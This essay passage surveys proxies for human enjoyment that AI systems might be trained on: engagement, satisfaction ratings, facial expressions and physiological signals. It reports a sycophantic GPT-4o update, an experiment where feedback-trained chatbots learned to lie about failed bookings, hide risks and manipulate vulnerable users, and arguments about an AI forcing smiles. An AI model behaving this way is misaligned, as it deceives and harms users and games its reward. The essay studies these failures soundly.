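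The two-selves model would still predict this finding. If some people's long sessions reflect work they meant to do and others' reflect habit, the two can cancel out and leave total time uninformative. In the same survey, 86 percent of people called their use a deliberate choice, but 38 percent said they sometimes reached for AI out of habit.

### Signs that engagement is tracking wanting alone

No single pattern proves that a system is raising wanting without liking, but several should prompt a designer to check:

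- Sessions become longer while people start fewer of them, or heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.
- People set time limits on themselves, or leave such limits in place when they could easily remove them.
- Extra time comes mostly after a prompt, an automatic next video or an attempt to leave.
- The items people choose most often are not the ones they rate highly afterwards.
- More use brings no increase in reported pleasure during the session.

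The last of these is the most direct, since the others can also arise when people enjoy something they would rather do less of. Random assignment makes all of them more informative. If a designer removes autoplay for a random half of users, and their sessions get shorter while their enjoyment stays the same, the lost minutes probably added little to their enjoyment.

### Asking in advance, and other repairs

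The simplest fix is to ask people beforehand what they want to see. Someone planning next week's viewing is further from the cue than someone watching a preview, so their answer should reflect a considered wish more than a momentary pull. The Twitter audit suggests that using stated preferences can make a feed less hostile. But people answering in advance are predicting their own enjoyment, and they may choose a film they won't enjoy, such as *Lawrence of Arabia*. A sensible compromise is to use the advance answers to decide what the system offers and let people choose freely among those options, as when the drama beat both the documentary and the reality show.

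Another approach keeps engagement data but weights each action by how much it reveals about what the user values. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treated whether a user values a post as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated its probability from all the user's actions on the post. To connect behaviour to value, they had to assume the meaning of one action, so they assumed that users do not value a post when they click Twitter's "See less often" button on it. When they applied the model to millions of users, a retweet counted as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger evidence than a click.

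The method depends heavily on that button. People who watch video after video without much pleasure may never press it, and the model would then learn little about them. The method also compares randomly chosen posts with posts that an algorithm selected, and assumes the selected ones are more valuable. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm trained to get clicks might select posts that attract more clicks without being more valuable.

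A system can also withhold suggestions. Uğurel and Yabe propose that a travel app should suggest an outing only if the person will probably enjoy it enough to justify the journey, or only if it is unlikely to be much worse than the best available alternative. Otherwise the app should suggest somewhere closer or nothing at all. They developed these rules in a simulation, where they could see what each traveller would have done without the suggestion. A real service could not see this, so it would have to withhold some suggestions at random and ask people who did and did not receive them how their day had gone. Engagement data could not replace those answers, because a withheld suggestion gets no clicks even if the person goes on to have a good afternoon.

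## Self-reported satisfaction and approval

People can usually say whether they enjoyed an afternoon, which clicks cannot show. Developers collect these reports in many forms, from a thumbs-up button to a long questionnaire, and the word "satisfaction" covers at least four different kinds.

### Four reports under one name

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with their sister. They could tap the thumbs-up under the reply, say how they feel while reading it, recall a week later how pleasant the conversation was, or rate their life as a whole.

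| Report | What it mainly tracks | How a system could raise it without raising liking |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a reply | A judgement of the reply, and whether it was what the person hoped to hear | Flatter the person, agree with them, hide mistakes |
| Momentary feeling | Liking, if the question comes during the experience | Ask only at good moments |
| Remembered enjoyment | Memory of the episode, especially its peak and its end | Improve the last minute |
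| Life satisfaction | How a person's life compares with their standards | Persuade the person to expect less |

Approval tracks liking only when the person came for pleasure. People can approve of correct but unwelcome tax advice, or laugh at a joke without finding it helpful. Approval also depends on what people can see, so they may give a confident wrong answer the same thumbs-up as a right one.

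Reports of momentary feeling come closest to measuring liking, provided the system doesn't choose when to ask. Suppose a user would rate 20 minutes of an hour-long session at 8 out of 10 and the other 40 minutes at 4. The average for the hour is 5.3, but an app that asks only during the good part records an 8. Asking at random times prevents this bias.

Remembered enjoyment has the weakness shown in the cold-water experiment, so a compliment in the last minute could improve a user's memory of a tedious hour. Life satisfaction covers far more than one product, so a real improvement in an app may barely change it.

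Two other loopholes affect all four reports. One is to change who answers. If 60 of an app's 100 users would give it 4.5 stars and the other 40 would give it 2.5, the average is 3.7. If half the dissatisfied users leave, or the app stops asking them, the average rises to 4.0 although nobody is happier. The other is to change how people use the scale. An app that tells users that five stars means "no problems" will get fives from people who would otherwise give it four.

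### Comparing answers across people and times

Averaging ratings assumes that the step from two stars to three is as large as the step from four to five, and that different people mean the same thing by four stars. Economists dispute both assumptions.

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that a survey offering the answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" records their order but not the distances between them. Researchers who code the answers as 3, 2 and 1 choose those distances themselves, and a different choice can reverse a result.

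*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) gives an example from American data for 1973 to 2006. As average income grew, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell, with the "very happy" share falling about twice as much. If the steps between the answers are equal, mean happiness fell slightly. But if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", mean happiness rose. Neither change was statistically significant.

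Bond and Lang's own method is more general. Suppose happiness in each of two groups follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Stretching the upper end of the scale with an exponential function gives each group a new mean of

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

where c is the strength of the stretch. The variance now affects the mean, so a group with a lower μ but more variation can overtake the other. This happens once c exceeds twice the difference in means divided by the difference in variances. With means of 0.6 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 1.44, the order reverses at c = 0.45. That requires much less skew than the distribution of US incomes, which Bond and Lang used as a reference point. An AI system could produce such a pair of groups by delighting some users and leaving others slightly worse off.

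Bond and Lang (2018) reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. In an empirical appendix, they also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way. They rejected this wherever the data allowed a test, although the test assumes that some version of the scale produces bell curves. They also note that the American survey asked about marital happiness before general happiness in every year but 1972, which may have affected how much people's marriages influenced their answers about general happiness. A system that writes its own questionnaire could exploit such effects through the order of its questions.

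Kaiser and Vendrik replied that reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, but experimental evidence suggests they use it roughly evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested the problem on a larger scale in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026) by reproducing 73 economics papers on well-being, which contained more than 28,000 estimates. About 25 percent of results changed sign under some plausible degree of unevenness, and about 60 percent did if any degree was allowed. Precise estimates and results from natural experiments were less likely to change sign. The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable than their signs, which matters for any system that weighs one person's gain against another's loss.

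These replies mainly concern the spacing of the answers. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, which defends the use of such scales, compares uneven spacing to a bent measuring stick. In this comparison, people who use a scale differently have sticks of different lengths, and someone whose use changes over time has a stick that grows or shrinks. The paper argues that small departures from a perfect scale may do little harm.

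Randomly assigning people to two versions of an app deals with differences in how people use a satisfaction scale, because both groups should get a similar mixture. It doesn't help if one version changes how people use the scale. Kaiser (2026), in *Some comments on Benjamin et al*, raises the question of how interventions affect scale use, and warns that following the same people over time does not solve the problem if their use of the scale shifts.

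### A happiness index as a policy target

Governments considered making happiness a target before AI developers did. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, Frey and Stutzer (2008) accepted that researchers had become much better at measuring well-being, but rejected the idea that governments should maximize total happiness. In another version of the argument, they objected that maximization ignores incentives and reduces citizens to "metric stations". They wanted happiness research to improve the processes through which people express their preferences.

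In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) argued that once a national happiness index becomes the official goal, the government has a reason to manipulate it and citizens have a reason to answer strategically. For example, a government might hold its survey just after a tax cut, and its opponents might report being miserable. Frey and Gallus argued that these incentives would distort the index even if it had previously measured happiness accurately.

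This argument is based on incentives and includes no data on how large the distortion would be. Strategic answering may be rare in a national survey, since one answer barely affects the result. A personal assistant gives its user a stronger incentive to answer strategically, because a thumbs-down may change how it responds to that user. The assistant's developer is in the same position as the government, except that an optimizer can distort the answers without anyone intending it.

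### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

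OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

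The user test could not independently check the new reward because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. A model that had learned to earn more approval would do well on these measures. Of the pre-release evidence OpenAI describes, only the testers' impressions suggested a problem with the model.

The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

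### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of the ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies as those users might, and training made well-rated replies more likely.

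The conversations covered four situations, with about 128,000 different openings:

- **Therapy-style talk:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking a ticket:** the booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
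- **Advice about a risky action:** users who took the risk had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers.
- **Political questions:** the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. But the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward them, and most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Those users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users were described in ways that suggested independence. Even when just 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them and give it to them,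 while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A developer could easily miss this. If a chatbot behaves badly with 2 percent of users, a random sample of 50 conversations contains one bad example on average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the targeted chatbot and the original model.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more. In the booking task, however, this led to a subtler problem, as the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling.

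The study shows that a small exploitable minority can be enough to produce such behaviour, but it included no real users, so it does not show how many people would reward it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built a similar task in which trusting users rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with their delusions and sceptical users did not. When the researchers optimized the chatbot's written instructions instead of its internal weights, the instructions often described the strategy openly. Deleting those passages reduced the behaviour, although the model that made the deletions already had information about what to look for.

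### How agreement affects people seeking advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), examines how real people react to agreement. The researchers first compared 11 language models, including GPT-4o, with people. Across requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. The Decoder describes one writer who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted Reddit reply said that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

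The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effects of sycophancy, in points on seven-point scales.

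| Outcome | First imagined-dispute experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The same pattern appeared in the second imagined-dispute experiment. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but sycophancy influenced both groups' judgements about equally. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of people who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received a sycophantic one.

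A system trained on these quality ratings would therefore learn to be sycophantic. It is less clear that approval would rise without liking, because people probably enjoy hearing that they were right, and the experiments did not measure pleasure. As in the budget model, much of the harm comes from what the target leaves out. Here it leaves out the effect on the sister, who never gets an apology.

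"Dependence", in the study's title, is also a strong word for what the researchers measured, a stated willingness to come back after one exchange. They could not separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of criticism because they had no neutral condition. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

### Asking later about regret and progress

One response is to ask users to judge a reply later instead of immediately. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call on AI companies to offer at least one optional mode optimized for long-term well-being. Days or weeks after a conversation, consenting users would answer questions about regret, clarity or progress toward their goals. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the system, and would train on them only where research had validated them.

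A user might repeatedly ask an AI whether an ambiguous message means that another person is interested in them. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be correct. But over several weeks, such replies can keep the user from facing the situation, and this would not show up in the rating of any single reply.

The first difficulty is that delayed answers are sparse. If 1,000 people each receive 300 replies in a month and a tenth of those people complete a follow-up survey, the developer gets 100 answers about the effects of 300,000 replies. The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. Follow-ups also require the developer to keep asking about private matters. Anderson and colleagues agree that this is a risk and want companies to collect as little as possible, but they point out that companies currently optimize engagement instead, which also shapes people's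 lives.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those replies contributed to the result. Anderson and colleagues describe three possible approaches. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. A more expensive one is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. If Φ is that prediction, each reply can earn the change it produces, and over a conversation of T replies these rewards add up to

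(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

The system then gets feedback after every reply and gains nothing by adding replies that leave the prediction unchanged. But the predictor could have its own loopholes. Another approach is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out, which avoids judging individual replies but requires many more delayed answers than the other approaches.

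None of these methods ensures that the delayed outcome is the right one. Regret is still a self-report, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a system could reduce it through sycophancy. Sycophantic replies made people more certain that they had been right, which would give them less reason to report regret. A system could also improve reported progress by persuading users to set easier goals. Delaying the measurement makes it less useful for a system to end a conversation pleasantly, but it also gives the system more time to change the standards by which people judge the result.

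Paternalism is also a concern, because someone must decide when a user's long-term interests justify disagreeing with them. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels would still steer people's choices. Coach mode also does nothing for users who never select it, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated replies that took their side higher on average.

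## Facial expressions

One of the oldest proposals for a machine that makes people happy comes from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001). In *Super-intelligent Machines*, he suggested that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language, rather than by asking them. The engineers would then use these machines' outputs to reward a far more capable system, so that people's happiness reinforced its behaviour and their unhappiness discouraged it.

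Hibbard foresaw that a machine maximizing average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, since that would raise the average. Hibbard's model was the love of a mother who values each of her children and gives the most care to the one who needs it most.

### The argument over smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked in a draft book chapter whether such a system would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces.

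Yudkowsky later explained the reasoning in *Magical Categories*. Suppose the training photographs of smiles are labelled as positive examples, and those of frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these labels, but only the second covers a tiny smiley face. None of the photographs shows one, so they don't determine which rule the machine learns. If it learns the second rule and later becomes able to build things out of molecules, it will be able to get reward far more easily from tiny faces than from happy people.

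In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, and tiny pictures would not fool it. Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky was criticizing an old design. In a 2004 version, the machine kept relearning what happiness looks like, guided by whether people agreed with it. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) changed the target to expressions of long-term life satisfaction, to stop machines from pandering to immediate pleasure.

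Yudkowsky answered that grouping images as a person would is difficult, even though telling two of them apart is easy. People reject the smiley face because they know what they want the machine to do, which the photographs do not show. Even with relearning, a machine could manufacture things that count as people agreeing under its own criteria.

Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the recognizer labels every face exactly as Hibbard would. While the system is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can force people's faces into a permanent smile.

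The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar example in the book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarizes it, an AI asked to make people smile acts directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry. Bostrom grants that such a clever system would know what the person meant, but says its goal would still be smiles. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reports a stronger objection, from Hibbard and others, that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. That fits how people use the word "intelligence", but it does not explain what would make the system change its goal. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), notes that an AI will manipulate people only if doing so increases its utility. If its utility is a count of smiles, manipulation will often increase it.

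The exchange involves two separate failures. A classifier can count something that is not a smile, or a person can actually smile without feeling pleasure. Better recognition fixes only the first. The second doesn't require a superintelligence, since people already smile on request for school photographs. Controlling the facial muscles directly also has a precedent. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* recounts how the French doctor Duchenne de Boulogne used electricity to isolate the action of individual facial muscles in work published in 1862.

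### Why an adult's face is weaker evidence

In the taste reactivity test, the experimenter controls what causes the rat's expression, and the rat has no social reason to fake it. Young infants also have no social reason to fake their expressions. Charles Darwin proposed that a baby's smile signals strong pleasure when the eyes also narrow, and *Darwin's Duchenne* (Mattson, Cohn and colleagues, 2013) reports that later research supported this.

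Adults also smile for other reasons. *No smile like another* lists smiles of embarrassment and sadness, and smiles that people produce because a situation calls for one. Some people smile when they are frustrated, so a system that treats smiles as a sign of happiness could mistake frustration it caused for happiness.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed how well faces reveal six emotions, including happiness. They asked whether people make the expected face when they feel the emotion (reliability), whether they make it only then (specificity), and whether the answers hold across situations and cultures (generalizability). The largest analysis they cite combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the expected face in about 22 percent of emotional episodes. The intensity of the expression correlated with the intensity of the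 emotion at 0.31 on average, so one accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other.

Specificity is harder to judge because most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion. Two studies of judo winners suggest that interacting with other people strongly affects whether someone smiles. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Facing an audience predicted these smiles better than the athletes' reported happiness did.

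Barrett and colleagues concluded that faces are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring what a person feels. They also acknowledged that no objective test can establish that someone is happy, which limits the evidence on both sides. Most studies instead compare faces with self-reports or with the researcher's own expectations, so a low correlation might mean that either the face or the report is a poor measure.

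### The defence of expressions

Defenders of expression coding think critics have misread the data. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average correlation of 0.30 and concluded that the six emotions they studied do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, replied that the same data show a large association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They also said the analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that compared each person with themselves. Including these, they argued, would have strengthened the association.

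The two sides disagree more about what counts as a strong correlation than about the data. A correlation of 0.3 is good support for the theory that emotions influence faces, but a weak basis for deciding whether a particular person is enjoying a film. Reisenzein (2013) notes that studies of whether faces match feelings have most often examined amusement. A system trained on smiles may therefore be good at detecting enjoyment of a joke but bad at detecting enjoyment of a hot bath.

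*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence that faces can indicate feelings when many are averaged. The team, which included employees of the emotion-AI company Hume AI, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. A model used one person's face to predict how people in the same country felt about a video on average. Its predictions had a correlation with their reports of 0.26 for the United States and 0.14 for Japan. With enough faces averaged together, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80, respectively.

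A formula in the study shows how quickly averaging helps. If one recording captures a share s of the relevant variation, N recordings capture

Ns / (1 − s + Ns)

For American participants, s was 0.145, so ten recordings capture about 63 percent. For Japanese participants, s was 0.031, so ten recordings capture about 24 percent.

Averaging across people is useful to a film studio choosing between two endings, but a personal assistant has only one person's face to watch. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If a system prompts everyone to smile politely, the average will still show a polite smile. Cowen and colleagues also instructed participants to use their faces expressively, after some people in pilot tests said they had held back.

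Facial expressions also differ between cultures. A model trained on American faces had a correlation of only 0.01 in Japan, which rose to 0.67 once the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country tend to move their faces. Only 61 Japanese people took part, but the result suggests that much of the difference is in the intensity of expressions rather than their meaning. Without that adjustment, a system that counts smiles would rate reserved people as unhappy.

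### Looking for the genuine smile

Counting only Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks and are reputed to be genuine, would probably do little to improve a happiness measure based on smiles. In *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, Girard, Shandar and colleagues studied 136 people who heard a joke, improvised a silly song, had darts thrown near their heads and held a hand in ice water. They found 751 smiles in about a minute of video per person. Broader smiles went with more reported amusement, though the correlation was only 0.28. Raised cheeks added little, because broad smiles tend to raise the cheeks whatever the person feels. Accounting for breadth cut the apparent effect of the cheeks by 64 percent.

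A system that kept whatever produced the broadest smiles could select for posed ones. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* reports an experiment in which posed Duchenne smiles had an average intensity of 3.37, compared with 2.85 for spontaneous ones. This would be an extremal Goodhart effect, because broader smiles go with more amusement in ordinary conditions but may not when a system selects for the most intense ones.

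Facial electromyography, which Korb and colleagues used in their drug study, measures expressions more precisely by recording the muscles directly. It can detect contractions too small to see. Recording the brow as well as the cheek is useful because a slight frown may reveal displeasure behind a polite smile.

Electrodes remove most of the classifier's errors, while cameras make many more, at least outside the laboratory. In a 2017 contest, programs that detected facial movements in everyday photographs were less than 83 percent accurate, though detectors have probably improved since then. However, Barrett and colleagues found only 123 published articles that used facial electromyography, which measures muscle activity with electrodes, and none recorded natural expressions in daily life. Electrodes also can't distinguish forced smiles from spontaneous ones, because they detect that a muscle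 contracted but not why.

### Systems that learned from faces

Researchers have built small versions of Hibbard's idea. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used facial reactions to improve a program that draws sketches of cats, crabs, rhinoceroses and other things. They first confirmed in a seven-person pilot that smiles went with higher ratings of the sketches. Webcams then recorded 28 people as they looked at 334 sketches. One neural network learned to predict people's expressions from the list of numbers that the program turns into a sketch. A second learned to adjust those numbers to make the predicted expression more positive.

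In a blind test, 76 new viewers looked more amused and less sad when viewing the adjusted program's sketches than when viewing the original's. Another 79 people compared pairs of sketches and preferred the adjusted program's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. The second test matters more because the program was not trained on stated preferences. It shows that lightly optimizing for facial expressions can improve something else that people care about.

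People in the study also smiled for reasons other than liking the drawing. They smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the webcam, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. The program learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. These may have been better drawings, or people may have been smiling back at the cats. Jaques and colleagues suggested that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against their interests. Yudkowsky objects that this holds only while pleasing people is the easiest way to get the expression. A program that can only draw cats has few other ways to get it.

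In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used data to learn what facial expressions meant, instead of assuming that a smile means something good. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers then trained a network to infer the points from people's faces and head movements.

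The six researchers tested how much information the faces contained by watching the recordings, without knowing which object was which, and trying to rank the three objects by value. On average they put about 60 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the best of them got about 78 percent. The trained network could also rank the events, improve the taxi's driving from live reactions, and judge a robot sorting rubbish, a task it had not trained on. But the faces were reactions to gaining or losing money, and someone can frown at a lost fare while still enjoying the game.

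### The European ban at work and in education

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the text contains no exception for people who consent.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes images of faces. Under its preamble, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile does not count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A system that treats smiles as a proxy for happiness makes such an inference. Jaques and colleagues mention a robot tutor that used children's facial expressions as its reward, and a European school probably could not use it today. Elsewhere, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as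 high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it.

The preamble cites the limited reliability, specificity and generalizability of such systems as part of the reason for the ban. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three standards. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. That imbalance makes the measure less accurate as well as more intrusive, because employees whose managers can see their happiness scores have a good reason to smile at the camera even when they are unhappy.

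### Signs that a smile-trained system is failing

| What the designer sees | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles increase but private enjoyment ratings do not | The system has found a cause of smiling other than pleasure | Keep the ratings out of training and compare with the original system |
| People smile mainly when the system greets, thanks or smiles at them | Politeness | Remove its face and voice for a random half of users |
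| Smiles follow errors, or appear with a tense brow | Frustration or embarrassment | Look at what happened just before each smile |
| The system offers more and more jokes, baby animals and smiling faces | It neglects pleasures that rarely show on the face | Ask people what they enjoyed that it no longer offers |
| The system does most for people with expressive faces | The score reflects expressiveness | Compare each person with their own usual expression |

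The first check is the most informative and can be done with few resources. The sketching study needed only a copy of the original program and 79 people to say which drawing they preferred.

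## Physiological and wearable signals

Sweaty palms are harder to fake than a smile. *Ear Thermography as a Candidate Dynamic Index of Sympathetic and Parasympathetic Activity* describes the hope that bodily signals would therefore give unbiased, continuous measures of feeling, good enough to predict what people will buy. A watch can also record some of these signals all day without asking the wearer anything. But they may not show whether someone is enjoying themselves.

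### What the sensors record

Most of the common signals depend on the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and blood vessels without conscious effort. Its two main branches are the sympathetic, which prepares the body for action, and the parasympathetic, which dominates at rest.

| Signal | What the sensor records | Nerves involved | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
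| Skin conductance | How easily a weak current crosses the skin, which rises with sweat | Sympathetic | Heat, exertion |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Both branches | Exercise, caffeine, mental effort |
| Heart-rate variability | Differences in the time between beats | Mainly parasympathetic, for the usual short-term measures | Posture, breathing |
| Pupil size | Width of the pupil | Both branches | Light |
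| Breathing | Rate and depth | Nerves to the breathing muscles, partly under voluntary control | Talking, exertion |
| Skin temperature | Warmth, which depends on blood flow near the surface | Sympathetic | Room temperature |

*A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* notes that the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches of the autonomic nervous system can become active independently, so a measure of one does not show what the other is doing. A faster heartbeat can come from more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity or both.

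Neither branch of the autonomic nervous system responds only to pleasure. According to *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, sympathetic activity dominates in fear and anger, while parasympathetic activity dominates in contentment and sadness. A high arousal reading may therefore mean delight or terror, and a low one may mean contentment or sadness. Sensors can also respond to wanting as readily as to liking. For example, someone waiting for a slot machine to stop may be highly aroused by a reward they will barely enjoy.

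Researchers disagree about how far heart rate measures arousal rather than valence. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* treats skin conductance and pupil size as measures of arousal, but groups heart rate with facial muscle activity as a measure of valence. If that were right in general, heart rate should change differently in pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

### What the meta-analyses found

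Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. They combined 202 laboratory studies, with 8,443 participants, that tried to induce an emotion and measured the body's response. The table gives the average change from baseline, in standard deviations, for two signals. Skin conductance responses are brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance.

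| Emotion | Heart rate | Skin conductance responses |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 0.07, not significant | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 0.21, not significant | 0.15, not significant |

Heart rate rose about as much in sadness as in happiness, which is evidence against the idea that it tracks valence. Skin conductance distinguished emotion from no emotion fairly well but hardly distinguished one emotion from another. Publication bias may also have inflated the happiness results. When Siegel and colleagues modelled severe publication bias, the average effect for happiness across all signals fell from 0.32 to 0.18.

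A classifier trained on all the signals, which had each failed individually, identified the right category in 31.5 percent of 241 cases. Always answering "anger" would have been right 31.1 percent of the time, since 75 of the cases were anger. Of the 39 happiness cases, the classifier recognized 5 and labelled 11 as anger.

This evidence against wearables is weaker than it looks. Each case was a group's average response in one study, and an algorithm had to fill in more than half of the values because most studies recorded only a few signals. Researchers who think emotions have distinct bodily patterns also argue that pictures and film clips in a laboratory are too mild to produce them. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* tracked signals over time and found that some patterns clustered in particular emotion trials. But everyone in that study watched the clips in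 the same order, so fatigue or the order could have contributed to the clustering.

Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions*, looked only at pleasant states, which matter most for a happiness measure. They reviewed 180 studies with 6,546 participants, covering 11 emotions, including amusement, contentment, pride and craving. These emotions produced "no or weak and highly variable increases" in autonomic activity. A deposited copy of the review includes 686 effect sizes, an average of about 62 per emotion across all the signals. Behnke and colleagues present their conclusions as hypotheses for further testing.

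*Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* goes too far in inferring from this review that autonomic measures can detect only negative valence. Pleasure is hard to detect because pleasant emotions produce weak responses, but Siegel and colleagues' results show that a strong response does not reliably indicate an unpleasant emotion.

### The bridge experiment

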